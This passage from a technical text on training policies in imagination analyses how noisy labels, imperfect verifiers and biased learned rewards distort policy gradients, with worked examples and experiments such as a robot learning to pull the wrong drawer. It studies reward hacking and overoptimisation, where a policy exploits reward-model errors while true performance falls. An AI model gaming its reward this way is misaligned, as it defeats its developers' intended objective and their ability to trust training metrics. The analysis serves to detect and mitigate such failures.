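The corollary also leaves out the cost of producing a rollout, which favours accurate labels. As c approaches zero, the recommended number of rollouts grows without limit, but every rollout takes computing time, and a lot of it if a video model has to generate hundreds of frames. If each rollout has a fixed cost c₀ before anyone labels it, the budget pays for B/(c + c₀) rollouts, and the quantity to minimise is

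(c + c₀) σ²(c).

For the power law with m below 1, setting the derivative to zero gives c = m(c + c₀). The best price is therefore

c* = m c₀ / (1 − m),

at which labels take up a share m of the total cost of a rollout. The next table gives the noise variance for m = 0.5, with A and B set to 1.

| Label cost per rollout | No fixed cost | Fixed cost of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
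| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 5 |
| 64 | 8 | 8.5 |

The cheapest labels are the best choice when there is no fixed cost. With a fixed cost, the best price is 4, and the cheapest labels leave more than twice as much noise as labels at that price. A rough estimate of the best price is good enough, since paying four times that price or a quarter of it raises the variance by only 25%.

For the curve with a noise floor, the best price also rises from zero to √(A c₀)/σ_floor. If m is 1 or more, the most accurate labels available are best when only label noise matters.

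The best number of raters to average per rollout depends on both the cost of generating rollouts and the ordinary variance of the gradient. Suppose a rollout costs c₀ to generate and c₁ for each rating, the ordinary variance of the gradient from one rollout is V₀, and the noise of a single rater adds V₁. With n raters per rollout and a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to (c₀ + n c₁)(V₀ + V₁/n), which is lowest at n = √(c₀V₁ / (c₁V₀)). If generating a rollout costs four times as much as a rating and V₁ equals V₀, two raters per rollout are best. This assumes that cheap labels are noisier but not biased, because collecting more labels with the same bias does not remove it.

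### Noise that the reward model has learned

Suppose the robot can open the drawer in two ways, with true rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. Each action gets 25 labels with a standard deviation of 1, and r̂ for each action is the average of its labels. Each average then has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.28. Because the true difference is 0.1, r̂ is higher for the worse action about 36% of the time.

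Once r̂ ranks the worse action higher, more imagined rollouts can't correct the error, because the same r̂ scores them all. They only make the estimated gradient towards the worse action more precise. Cutting the risk of this error to 5% takes about 541 labels per action. The general formula is 2(1.645σ/Δ)², where Δ is the difference between the true rewards, so halving Δ quadruples the number of labels needed.

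If each update instead uses 25 fresh labels per action, a single update still favours the worse action 36% of the time. But 22 small updates use 550 labels per action, and their combined effect favours the worse action only about 5% of the time. A given number of labels averages out noise equally well whether the labels are fixed or fresh, but new rollouts add labels only in the fresh case.

The misranking in this example loses only 0.1 in reward, and larger mistakes are rarer. With the same 25 labels, r̂ misranks two actions whose rewards differ by 0.5 about 4% of the time. But policies usually choose among many actions, and noise can raise the average label of any of them. If one action is worth 1.0 and nine others are worth 0.9, r̂ ranks one of the nine highest about 80% of the time.

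A neural reward model fits one function to all the labels instead of averaging each action's labels separately. Errors on similar states and actions therefore partly cancel, and the model may need fewer labels than the example suggests. However, a large network that trains for too long can reproduce individual noisy labels.

The function Φ(c) also applies to these labels if c is the price of a single label. A budget of B buys B/c labels, and their average has variance c σ²(c)/B. The fixed cost c₀ is then the cost of finding another state to label, and the calculation no longer includes the cost of generating rollouts for the policy.

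### Mixing predicted and measured scores

A single gradient estimate can also combine scores that are quick to compute with scores that are accurate. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained language models that write and test machine-learning programs. Running each program to measure its score was the slowest part of training, so they used a second language model to predict most of the scores. They still measured the scores for about a tenth of the groups of attempts.

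Prediction error can be divided into a bias, which remains after averaging repeated predictions for the same attempt, and zero-mean noise. Under this definition, if a fixed reward predictor r̂ always returns the same score for a given attempt, its error is entirely bias, even if the error came from noise in the training labels. Repeated queries can average out noise only when the predictor gives varying answers to the same query.

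In one analysis, the gradient from one group has variance V when the scores are measured and (1 + kσ²)V when they are predicted with noise of variance σ², where k is a constant. The convergence bound multiplies this noise by the step size, so smaller updates reduce its effect. The bound also has a bias term, which doesn't shrink with smaller updates or longer training.

The program combines the groups by weighting each one by the inverse of its variance. At the end of the warm-up phase, a measured group gets twice the weight of a predicted one. If those weights reflect the true variances, combining nine predicted groups with one measured group gives a variance of 0.182V, where V is the variance of one measured group. Equal weights would give 0.190V, and the nine predicted groups alone would give 0.222V. The weighting therefore reduces the variance only slightly in this case, and the measured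 scores may be more useful as a check on the predictions.

After correcting for systematic drift, the method estimates σ² from the remaining difference between predicted and measured scores. That difference also includes errors the predictor would repeat if it scored the same attempt again. The rule therefore gives predicted groups less weight when these errors grow. But it treats the errors as noise, and averaging does not remove them. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues report that training was three to four times faster than with measured scores alone and that the agents performed better. These results are for the whole method, including the drift correction.

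### Wrong yes-or-no labels

Many reward labels have only two values, such as 1 for an open drawer and 0 for a closed one. Let p be the false-positive rate, the probability that a failure gets a 1, and q the false-negative rate, the probability that a success gets a 0. If these rates are the same for all failures and all successes, the expected label is

p(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = p + (1 − p − q)r.

Suppose a failure is labeled a success with probability p, and a success is labeled a failure with probability q. This noise doesn't have mean zero, because errors can only raise the label of a failure and lower that of a success. The expected label is the true reward multiplied by 1 − p − q, plus p. As long as p + q is below 1, a success still has a higher expected label than a failure, and the policy gradient keeps its direction on average but shrinks by the factor 1 − p − q.

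With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the gradient has 70% of its original length. With p = q = 0.4, it has 20%, and matching the original signal-to-noise ratio takes roughly 25 times as many rollouts. At p + q = 1 the labels contain no information, and above 1 the gradient pushes the policy toward failure.

The constant p is harmless if every rollout has the same number of labels, but it can reverse the ranking of policies if rollouts vary in length. Suppose a rollout runs until the drawer is really open, each step gets a label, and p = q = 0.1. Without discounting, a policy that opens the drawer in the first step has an expected total of 0.9. A policy that waits 20 steps before opening it collects an expected 20 × 0.1 in false rewards, for an expected total of 2.9. Giving each rollout a single label avoids this.

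*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this model of wrong labels to language models that solve maths problems. A program called a *verifier* checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. These systems have no learned dynamics, so they show the effect of wrong rewards separately from errors in learned dynamics.

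Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The *backward correction* replaces the label with (label − p)/(1 − p − q), whose expected value is the true reward. For p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, a label of 1 becomes 1.29 and a label of 0 becomes −0.14. If p + q is close to 1, the small denominator makes the corrected rewards very large and amplifies errors in the estimates of p and q. The *forward correction* uses only q. It weights the log-probability gradient of an accepted answer by q and that of a rejected answer by q − 1.

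With uniform error rates, neither correction changes the average direction of a plain REINFORCE update. The backward correction shifts and rescales the label, and the forward correction weights the update by the uncorrected label minus a constant, 1 − q. GRPO's normalisation within each group would cancel a shift or rescaling of the labels, so Cai and colleagues insert the corrected values after normalisation. Part of any gain may therefore come from avoiding that step.

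The gains are modest on real verifier errors. A rule-based checker scored the answers, and a small language model rechecked a sample of the rejected ones to estimate q. Across four trained models, the forward correction raised the average score on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over the rule-based checker alone, in one case from 31.6% to 33.7%. Using the small model's verdicts directly as rewards for the rejected answers did worse than the rule-based checker for three of the four. In a harder test, the error rate depended on the format of the answer, which makes the error a form of bias. Uncorrected training ended at 17.6%, below the untrained model's 20.3%, while the corrections reached 31.2% and 31.9%.

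### How noise changes the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how uniform label errors affect GRPO over a whole training run. Let x be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a question. Averaged over the noise, x falls at a rate proportional to

(1 − p − q) x² (1 − x)² / s(x)

where s(x) is the standard deviation of the noisy labels, by which GRPO divides. If p + q is below 1, x goes to zero however noisy the labels are, provided that the policy sometimes gives a right answer to begin with. Noise changes how long this takes and not where it ends. Rad and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and found the predicted change from learning to unlearning at p + q = 1.

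The formula also shows that the two kinds of error slow learning at different stages. When nearly every answer is right and q is zero, nearly every label is 1, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it amplifies the signal from the few failures. False negatives keep the standard deviation large and remove this amplification. By the paper's late-stage formulas, reducing errors to one wrong answer in a thousand takes about 12% longer with p = 0.2 and q = 0 than with no label errors, but about eight times as long with p = 0 and q = 0.2.

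False positives should hurt more than false negatives early in training, when most answers are wrong. The coding results in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, fit this pattern. The model, which was still getting most programs wrong, scored 20.8% with clean labels. With noisy labels at 1 − p − q = 0.3, where p and q are the two error rates, it scored 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

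The prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning assumes unlimited training without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With such a penalty, noise also makes the final policy worse, because it shrinks the reward signal while the penalty stays the same. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no limit on the size of each update, in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the noise didn't cause the whole drop.

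### Fresh and fixed errors in experiments

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 374 short Python problems, with unit tests as the verifier. They added noise to the test results, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. In the main experiment, an error reversed the test results of every answer in a group.

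The average score on 90 validation problems was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one percentage point of that at error rates up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and dropped sharply at 40% and above. These measurements are imprecise because there were so few problems and runs. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

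Reversing all the rewards in a group together did less damage than independent errors. Reversing a group flips the sign of every answer's relative score, so at an error rate p the average update is 1 − 2p times its noise-free size, before any limit on update size. At an error rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 without noise to 0.891 when whole groups flipped, 0.864 when the results of single answers flipped, and 0.854 when single test results flipped. Most of these settings had only two runs, but a second model showed the same pattern.

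GRPO's normalisation probably explains this. If all eight answers in a group are right, correct labels give them equal rewards and the update is zero. Flipping all eight labels leaves the update at zero. If only one label is flipped, that answer gets a relative score of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so the policy learns from pure noise. For an algorithm that compares answers within groups, independent noise is therefore more harmful than noise that flips whole groups, even though it keeps the variance limit in Theorem 2 low.

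Two other papers tested fixed errors by putting wrong reference answers into the training data, so that every attempt at a question was graded against the same wrong answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's most common incorrect answer to each question as the wrong reference. Results mostly stayed close to those with clean data when up to 30% of the references were wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on maths and science. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%.

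*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no safe level of noise. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose, with measurable losses at 20% to 30%. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss over five maths benchmarks of 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8 points at 100%. Both papers used mistakes that the model already tended to make, so training reinforced them. This kind of noise is more harmful than random noise and closer to a bias.

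Models can tolerate some fixed errors in reference answers, even though repeated attempts at a question don't correct them, because the tests use other questions. Wrong references for different questions have little in common, so their effects on the model's general method partly cancel, much as errors in neighbouring labels do when a network fits a reward function. The model can instead memorise the wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that Llama models fit wrong references nearly as fast as correct ones, and that models which quickly reach high training rewards on clean data are generally less robust to wrong labels.

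When a policy is trained in imagination with a frozen reward model r̂, the model repeats its errors in every rollout, and the policy has to act well in the same kinds of states where those errors occur. The tolerance that Plesner and colleagues measured with fresh errors therefore doesn't carry over to such a policy.

The results also depend heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a Qwen model whose score on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although 1 − p − q was still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of them, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on the same problems by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1.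 A model should learn nothing from random rewards, so part of the apparent tolerance to noise may come from what Qwen models had learned before the experiments.

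## Systematic bias in the reward

If a camera angle makes a half-open drawer look fully open, every rollout that ends with a half-open drawer gets the same undeserved reward. More rollouts then make the gradient estimate more precise, but the gradient is still for the wrong reward.

### What a bias adds to the gradient

Let b(s, a) be the bias, so that the policy trains on r + b instead of r, and let B(θ) be the expected discounted sum of b over a rollout. Proposition 2 of Timor and colleagues gives the average of the REINFORCE estimate ĝ as

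g + ∇B(θ),

where g is the policy gradient for the true reward. The return is a sum, so the return under r + b is the return under r plus B(θ). REINFORCE estimates the gradient of whatever reward it receives, which here includes B(θ). (This again requires the factor γᵗ that their estimator omits.)

If V is the variance of the estimate from one rollout, the expected squared distance between ĝ and g is

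V/K + ‖∇B(θ)‖².

If the gradient estimate from one rollout has variance V = 1 and the reward bias adds a gradient of length 0.1, averaging 100 rollouts gives a mean squared error of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Averaging 10,000 rollouts gives 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, so a hundred times the computation removes only about half of the error.

Timor and colleagues state the result for rollouts under the true dynamics f. The same argument works under the learned dynamics f̂, but g is then the gradient of J(f̂, r), which already includes the effect of dynamics errors, and B(θ) averages the bias over imagined states.

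Both formulas depend on how b differs between actions, not on its overall size. An action becomes more probable if it leads to more bias than the policy's other actions from the same state. For example, an extra reward of 0.05 for one particular grasp makes that grasp more probable, while an extra 10 for every rollout has no effect.

Even a bias with a nonzero gradient can be harmless. If b is a positive multiple of r, the gradient gets longer but keeps its direction. More generally, a small step along g + ∇B still raises the true return if ∇B is shorter than g. But g shrinks to zero as the policy approaches a peak of the true return, and ∇B usually does not. A biased reward can therefore improve the policy at first and then pull it away from the peak.

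### Constants and shaping

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy collects the same extra total. A bias shared by a group of attempts is also harmless in algorithms that compare attempts within groups, such as GRPO. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), whose research agents learn mostly from predicted scores, prove that this bias cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. A predictor can therefore overrate every attempt at one task by 0.2 without affecting the update.

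*Potential-based shaping* is a less obvious harmless case. It assigns each state a number Φ(s), such as how close the gripper is to the handle, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a rollout of H steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

γᴴ Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

The policy does not affect the starting state. The other term vanishes over an infinite horizon if Φ is bounded, or in any episode that ends in a state with Φ = 0. A policy therefore can't gain reward by moving back and forth in front of the handle.

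Over a short imagined rollout, the shaping terms don't fully cancel. After 16 steps at γ = 0.997, 95% of Φ(s_H) remains in the return, so the policy gains by finishing near the handle. A critic that has learned the shaped returns corrects for this, because its estimate at the last step is lower by exactly Φ(s_H) than it would be without shaping. Errors in f̂ can also keep the terms from cancelling. If r̂ has learned the shaping term from real transitions, it uses the potential of the real next state, but the rollout continues from the predicted one. Each step then leaves an error of γ[Φ(f(s, a)) − Φ(f̂(s, a))], which a policy can exploit.

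A constant error in the reward can change which policy scores best if the policy influences how long an episode lasts. Without discounting, a constant error c adds c times the expected number of steps to the return. A positive error therefore favours longer episodes, as the false positives for a shut drawer did, while a negative error favours ending the episode by any means. Suppose the learned reward mistakenly subtracts 0.05 at each step, opening the drawer takes 30 steps and earns 1, and moving the gripper out of the workspace ends the episode after two steps. Opening the drawer then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and leaving the workspace scores −0.1, so the robot learns to leave.

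In *Dream to Remember* (2026), an imagined rollout ends once the success classifier's confidence exceeds 0.90, which prevents the policy from collecting more reward after completing the task. The same classifier also determines the reward, so a false positive rewards the policy for an unfinished task and ends the rollout early.

### Low average error and a bad policy

Suppose a policy chooses between two behaviours. The reward model gives A its correct value and overrates B.

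| Behaviour | True reward | Predicted reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If the policy chooses B with probability x, the true return is 0.6 − 0.4x and the predicted return is 0.6 + 0.1x. In the terms of Proposition 2, the true gradient is −0.4∇x and the bias adds 0.5∇x, which reverses its direction. Training therefore moves all the probability to B. The training curve shows the predicted return rising from about 0.6 to 0.7, but not the true return falling from about 0.6 to 0.2.

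A test before training would have shown little sign of the problem. If B makes up 1% of the test data, the mean absolute error is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. After training, B makes up all of the policy's behaviour and the mean absolute error is 0.5, a hundred times larger. In general, the error after training can be as large as the test error divided by the share of the test data that resembles what the trained policy does.

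*Regret* is the difference between the best true return available and the true return of the trained policy, here 0.4. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and co-authors, 2025) for the point that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation. A limit on the *largest* error would also limit regret. If r̂ were never wrong by more than 0.01, the chosen behaviour could be at most 0.02 worse than the best. But no finite test set can establish the largest error.

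Policies A and B are an example of *reward hacking*. Following earlier work, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this as a pair of policies that the true and learned rewards rank in opposite orders. The theorem on misranked policies covers wrong rewards as well as wrong dynamics. The paper also proves that if a wrong dynamics model misranks two policies, some wrong reward function misranks the same two under the true dynamics. The converse is false, because when the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, a wrong reward can reverse the policies' order but no dynamics model can.

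Starting with only a 1% probability of choosing B offers little protection. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of choosing B, and follows the average gradient. Then the probability x of choosing B grows at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x)², and going from 1% to 2% takes nearly half of the time needed to go from 1% to 50%. Someone who stopped watching during that phase would see almost no change. *SimHack* (2026) measured when reward hacking first appears in at least half of the rollouts. Policies that hacked more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach that point, and the same starting policy reached it at very different times under different training settings. The initial rate therefore poorly predicts when hacking takes over.

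### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues give unusually direct evidence that a biased reward changes what a robot learns. The robot has to open the middle drawer of several. They trained copies of the same policy in a physics simulator, changing only the reward. Some copies used rewards from Robometer or RoboReward-8B, which are learned models that compute reward from camera images. Others used the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. The simulator has no learned dynamics, so f̂ could not have caused the differences between the trained policies.

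Before training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it instead pulled the partly open upper drawer further out. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Task success | Wrong-drawer failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

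All the rewards improved task success, but the learned rewards also taught the policy to open the wrong drawer. A rising success rate therefore doesn't rule out a harmful bias. The effect carried over to a real arm in tests with 120 trials per reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, a learned reward, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. The 95% interval for the difference between the two trained policies runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

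The usual accuracy test missed the problem for the same reason as in the example with A and B. On the initial policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, which made up only about 17% of all failures, the figure was 54%, little better than chance. The other failures mostly showed little progress and were easy to recognise. Successes scored higher than these about 91% of the time, which kept the overall figure high.

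Luo and colleagues explain this result with the rule that training makes an outcome more frequent if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. An attempt at the wrong drawer can replace any other attempt, and most of those score low. Wrong-drawer failures therefore increase even if the reward model rates successes slightly higher. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy. Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict in advance which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-cube stacks. Robometer training raised their share from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

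A published training recipe for Robometer is affected by both this bias and the problem of episode length. It penalizes each step and ends the episode once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. On the drawer task, this rule stopped 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. Wrong-drawer failures again rose by 11.1 points, and success rose by 5.7 points.

The last row of the table shows a repair that needs no new labels. Before scoring an attempt, the program re-renders its images with every object that the instruction doesn't mention in its initial position. The upper drawer then looks untouched, so pulling it further out earns no extra reward. The repair requires a simulator that can move objects separately, and video models trained on camera images usually can't. It also removes only one kind of bias, the credit for moving the wrong object.

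### How the gap grows during optimisation

*Reward overoptimisation* is the stage of training in which the predicted reward rises while the true reward falls. Most measurements of it come from language models. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences and optimised policies against those models. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward first rose in proportion to √D, then levelled off or fell. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy's choices have moved from those of the starting policy.

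Aouad and colleagues add the number of reward labels, N_rew, which here counts comparisons between two answers. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If κ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min{D, log(1 + 2κN_rew)}).

Both limits come from picking the best of several draws. The best of n draws lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the average, and always choosing it moves the policy by about log n. N_rew comparisons involve at most 2N_rew answers, so the labels can't be used to identify an answer better than the best relevant one among them. Once D exceeds about log N_rew, further optimisation brings no further gain. Adding labels raises this limit slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log N_rew by only 40%.

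In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. A curve based on √log N_rew explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward. For the smallest model, a curve based on log N_rew fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain at that size.

The formula describes the ceiling on true reward, but not how true reward falls when a policy is optimised too far. The reward model in the proof predicts the average true reward given the labels, so its predictions are right on average for any policy, and optimising it too far would do no harm. True reward falls only if the reward model overrates what the policy moves towards. The labels in the experiments also came from the gold model, some with added random noise, so more labels always brought more information about the right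 reward. But if human raters all mistake a half-open drawer for an open one, more of their labels only make r̂ reproduce that mistake more precisely.

The pattern of early gains and later losses probably carries over to training in imagination, since it follows from a shrinking g and a persistent ∇B. The numbers don't carry over, because a language model gives one answer and gets one score, with no learned dynamics in between. In a rollout, the divergence adds up over the steps, and a changed policy also reaches states where both f̂ and r̂ may be wrong. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model and left tests with policy training to later work. In the drawer experiments, a particular failure had already become much more common while true success was still rising. Luo and colleagues regard the increase in this failure and the fall in true reward as two stages of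 the same process.

### Recalibrating predicted scores

Yang and colleagues correct the bias during training. They run the machine-learning programs in about one group in ten, which gives them pairs of predicted and measured scores. They use these pairs to fit a *monotone* map from predicted to measured scores, which may stretch or compress the scale but never reverses the order of two scores. They first fit the map after 200 pairs and refit it after every 64 new ones to follow the drift in the predictor's errors.

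A biased predictor can do harm even if it ranks all individual attempts correctly. Suppose a risky approach produces a program worth 0.9 half the time and 0.1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5, while a steady approach always produces one worth 0.6. If the predictor gets 0.9 and 0.1 right but predicts 0.4 for the program worth 0.6, it still ranks the three programs correctly, but the risky approach has the higher predicted average, 0.5 compared with 0.4. The monotone map corrects this by mapping 0.4 back to 0.6.

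The bias term in the convergence bound is proportional to B², where B here is the largest bias of any score. Longer training reduces this term only if the correction is applied, in which case the term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T once the number of training steps, T, is large enough.

The next table gives average results for agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters on 14 competitions they had not trained on. Results are percentiles of the human leaderboards.

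| Scores used in training | 4B agent | 9B agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured only | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| Predicted only | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Mixed, no correction | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| Mixed, noise correction only | 14.9 | 18.0 |
| Mixed, bias correction only | 15.7 | 19.4 |
| Mixed, both corrections | 16.4 | 21.6 |

Correcting the bias helped more than correcting the noise, which is consistent with the theory, and adding measured scores without correction helped little. For the larger agent, the full method used 349 GPU-hours, compared with 1,174 for measured scores only. The full method also scored higher, but the reason is unclear, because the theory implies only that it should approach the same optimum. With 14 competitions, differences of about a point are weak evidence.

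The guarantee assumes that the expected predicted score is a non-decreasing function of the true score, which rules out wrong rankings. In the example with A and B, the predicted scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so no monotone map can put B below A. With 99 measured attempts at A for each one at B, the best such a map can do is give both a score of 0.596. This removes the incentive to choose B but creates none to choose A. Because the map depends only on the predicted score, it also lowers every other attempt predicted at 0.7, including those whose true score is 0.7.

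The measured groups can correct the ranking if they have enough weight. If they make up a share w of the total weight and the other groups use uncorrected predictions, the gradient is (−0.4w + 0.1(1 − w))∇x, which favours A only if w is above 20%. With one measured group for every nine predicted ones, w is 18% when measured groups count double, as they do at the end of the method's warm-up, which is slightly too low. At the method's maximum weight of four, w is 31%, which is enough. In this example, the map can't correct the ranking alone, but once it has produced a tie, measured groups with any share of the weight can.

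Yang and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot arm, using Robometer's progress estimates as predictions and the simulator's success signal as the measurement. The simulator supplied the dynamics, so only the scores were predictions. Average success was 37.4% after imitation, 38.3% with the success signal alone, 39.2% with Robometer alone and 41.2% with the corrected mixture. They report success rates but not the kinds of failure, so wrong-object failures like those in the drawer task could have gone unnoticed.

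### Limiting change, ensembles and fresh labels

A common safeguard subtracts βD from the predicted return, where D measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by exp(predicted return/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting policy chooses B 1% of the time, how often the best policy chooses it depends strongly on β.

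| β | Divergence D | Share of B | Predicted return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.603 | 0.589 |
| 0.02 | 2.1 | 60% | 0.660 | 0.360 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99.6% | 0.700 | 0.202 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the damage here, but it also holds back real improvements. Suppose the example also includes a behaviour C that is worth 0.8, is scored correctly and also starts at 1%. With β = 0.1, C reaches only about 7%. With β = 0.02, it reaches 99% and displaces B, so the weaker penalty is now far better. The right strength depends on which behaviours r̂ overrates, which the team doesn't know. In the drawer experiments, policies trained on Robometer ended up about as far from the starting policy as policies trained on rewards without the bias, so divergence alone would not have identified the bad policies.

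Reward ensembles are meant to make that distinction by lowering the score where several reward models disagree. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles and similar pessimistic adjustments among the methods that reduce overoptimisation. The title of a 2023 paper they cite says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In the example, the policy would prefer A if the models disagreed enough about B to bring B's score below 0.6. But like ensembles of dynamics models, reward ensembles miss an error that all their members share, such as one learned from the same mistaken raters. They can therefore help with errors caused by too few labels, but much less with bias in the labels.

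*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) instead checks each proposed change to the policy before accepting it, by comparing the old and new policies on rollouts scored by a frozen evaluator. In a small box-moving task, this prevented reward hacking even when the rollouts came from a dynamics model trained on 50 episodes of random actions. The dynamics could be approximate because the check only compares two policies. But the check works only if the evaluator ranks the hacking rollouts below the others, and a reward model that scores B higher would approve the change.

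Fresh true labels can reverse a wrong ranking even if every reward model in an ensemble shares it, but their usefulness depends on when a team collects them. While B makes up 1% of behaviour, the team needs about 300 labelled rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Once training has raised B's share to 20%, 14 are enough. Labels from the current policy are therefore much more informative about the bias than the same number collected beforehand.

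The labels must also come from a more reliable source than the ones that caused the bias. The same raters looking at the same camera view would repeat the mistake, but a sensor on the drawer would avoid it. An imagined rollout has no physical drawer to measure, and even a perfect judge of its images can't detect when the world model has wrongly shown a success. To get a true label, the team has to run the policy on the real robot.

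## Which errors more sampling reduces

A team that trains a policy in imagination can add imagined rollouts, real transitions or reward labels. Each reduces a different part of the error in the policy gradient, and some error remains however much data the team adds.

### Rollouts reduce only the variance

Suppose f̂ and r̂ are fixed, and let Δ = J(f̂, r̂) − J(f, r) be the return gap of the current policy. The REINFORCE estimate ĝ equals, on average, the gradient of J(f̂, r̂). Improving the policy in reality requires the gradient of J(f, r), and the difference between the two gradients is ∇Δ. If V is the variance of the estimate from one rollout, the expected squared distance between ĝ and the true gradient is

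V/K + ‖∇Δ‖².

Proposition 2 of Timor and colleagues has the same form but covers only reward bias, whereas ∇Δ also includes the effect of errors in f̂. The cross term is zero because the random part of ĝ has mean zero and ∇Δ is the same for every rollout.

With V = 4, ‖∇Δ‖ = 0.5 and K = 16 rollouts, the sampling term V/K and the world-model term ‖∇Δ‖² are both 0.25, so the error is 0.50. With 1,600 rollouts, the sampling term falls to 0.0025 and the error to 0.2525. No number of rollouts brings the error below 0.25. In general, the two terms are equal when K = V/‖∇Δ‖². With more rollouts than that, the world model causes more of the error than sampling does.

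The vector ∇Δ is the sum of a part due to f̂ and a part due to r̂, which can partly cancel. If f̂ contributes (0.5, 0) and r̂ contributes (−0.4, 0), the sum has length 0.1. Perfect reward labels would remove the second part and increase the length to 0.5. Such cancellations are accidental, but they mean improving one model doesn't always improve the gradient.

*Look Back* (2026) measured the bias and variance of gradients estimated with a learned world model. At three stages of a policy's training, the estimated gradient pointed in almost the same direction as an unbiased one from a simulator, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.993. Bias was detectable at only one stage, where its square was 1.05, less than 2% of the squared error of a single batch. The gradient would therefore have to be averaged over roughly 50 batches or more before bias contributed as much error as sampling variance,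 so more rollouts are worthwhile in that setting. However, these policies had learned by REINFORCE with a learned baseline, so training had not pushed them towards the world model's errors.

Smaller updates help in much the same way as more rollouts. In Yang and colleagues' convergence bound, smaller updates reduce the variance term but not the bias term.

### What each kind of data reduces

The next table lists the main sources of error and what happens to each as a team increases one of the three sample counts.

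| Source of error | More transitions (N_dyn) | More labels (N_rew) | More rollouts (K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance differences between rollouts | stays | stays | falls as 1/K |
| Fresh label noise on every rollout | stays | stays | falls as 1/K if errors are independent between rollouts |
| Label noise that r̂ has learned | stays | falls if new labels have independent errors | stays |
| Too few transitions to train f̂ | falls if they cover what the policy does | stays | stays |
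| Too few labels to train r̂ | stays | falls if they cover the states that r̂ scores | stays |
| A network that cannot represent the true map | stays | stays | stays |
| Bias in the labels | stays | stays | stays |

The errors in the last two rows need a different remedy, such as a better network or a more reliable source of labels. For the other rows, the conditions and the speed at which each error falls matter as much as the counts.

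### How fast the two models learn

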